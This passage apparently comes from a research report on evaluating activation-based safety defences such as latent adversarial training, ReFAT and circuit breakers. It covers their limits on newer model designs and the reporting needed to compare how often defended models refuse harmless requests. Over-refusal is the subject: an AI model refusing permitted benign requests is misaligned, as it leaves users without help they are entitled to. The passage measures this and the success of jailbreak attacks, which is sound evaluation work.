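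Defences that work on activations may also be less effective on newer model designs. Nguyen and colleagues left out a small Gemma 4 model because it feeds separate token embeddings into each layer, which invalidates their method of swapping activations between prompts. They also avoided models that send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, because effects in those models are harder to trace to one component. Latent adversarial training, ReFAT and circuit breakers don't swap activations between prompts, but they do perturb or redirect activations at chosen layers, so researchers would need to test them again on such models.

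### What a comparison should report

A reader can't tell whether one method refuses less than another unless the comparison gives at least the following:

- The exact checkpoint, the model it started from and the number of training runs. If there are several runs, the paper should give the spread as well as the average.
- The benign test questions, including how many there were and whether training or tuning used any from the same collection.
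- The chat template, system prompt, temperature and numerical precision. All the models should have the same settings, except where a model needs its own template.
- The rule for counting refusals, with separate counts for partial refusals and gibberish. A person should check a sample of the answers from every defence.
- Refusal rates for the original model and for a refusal-trained version that used the same harmful requests and retain data.
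- Results on ordinary requests and on a borderline test that none of the methods trained on, alongside attack success rates for the same checkpoints and a named grader.

Researchers should also publish the models' answers to the harmless questions. Others could then apply a different scoring rule without guessing how the original one worked.
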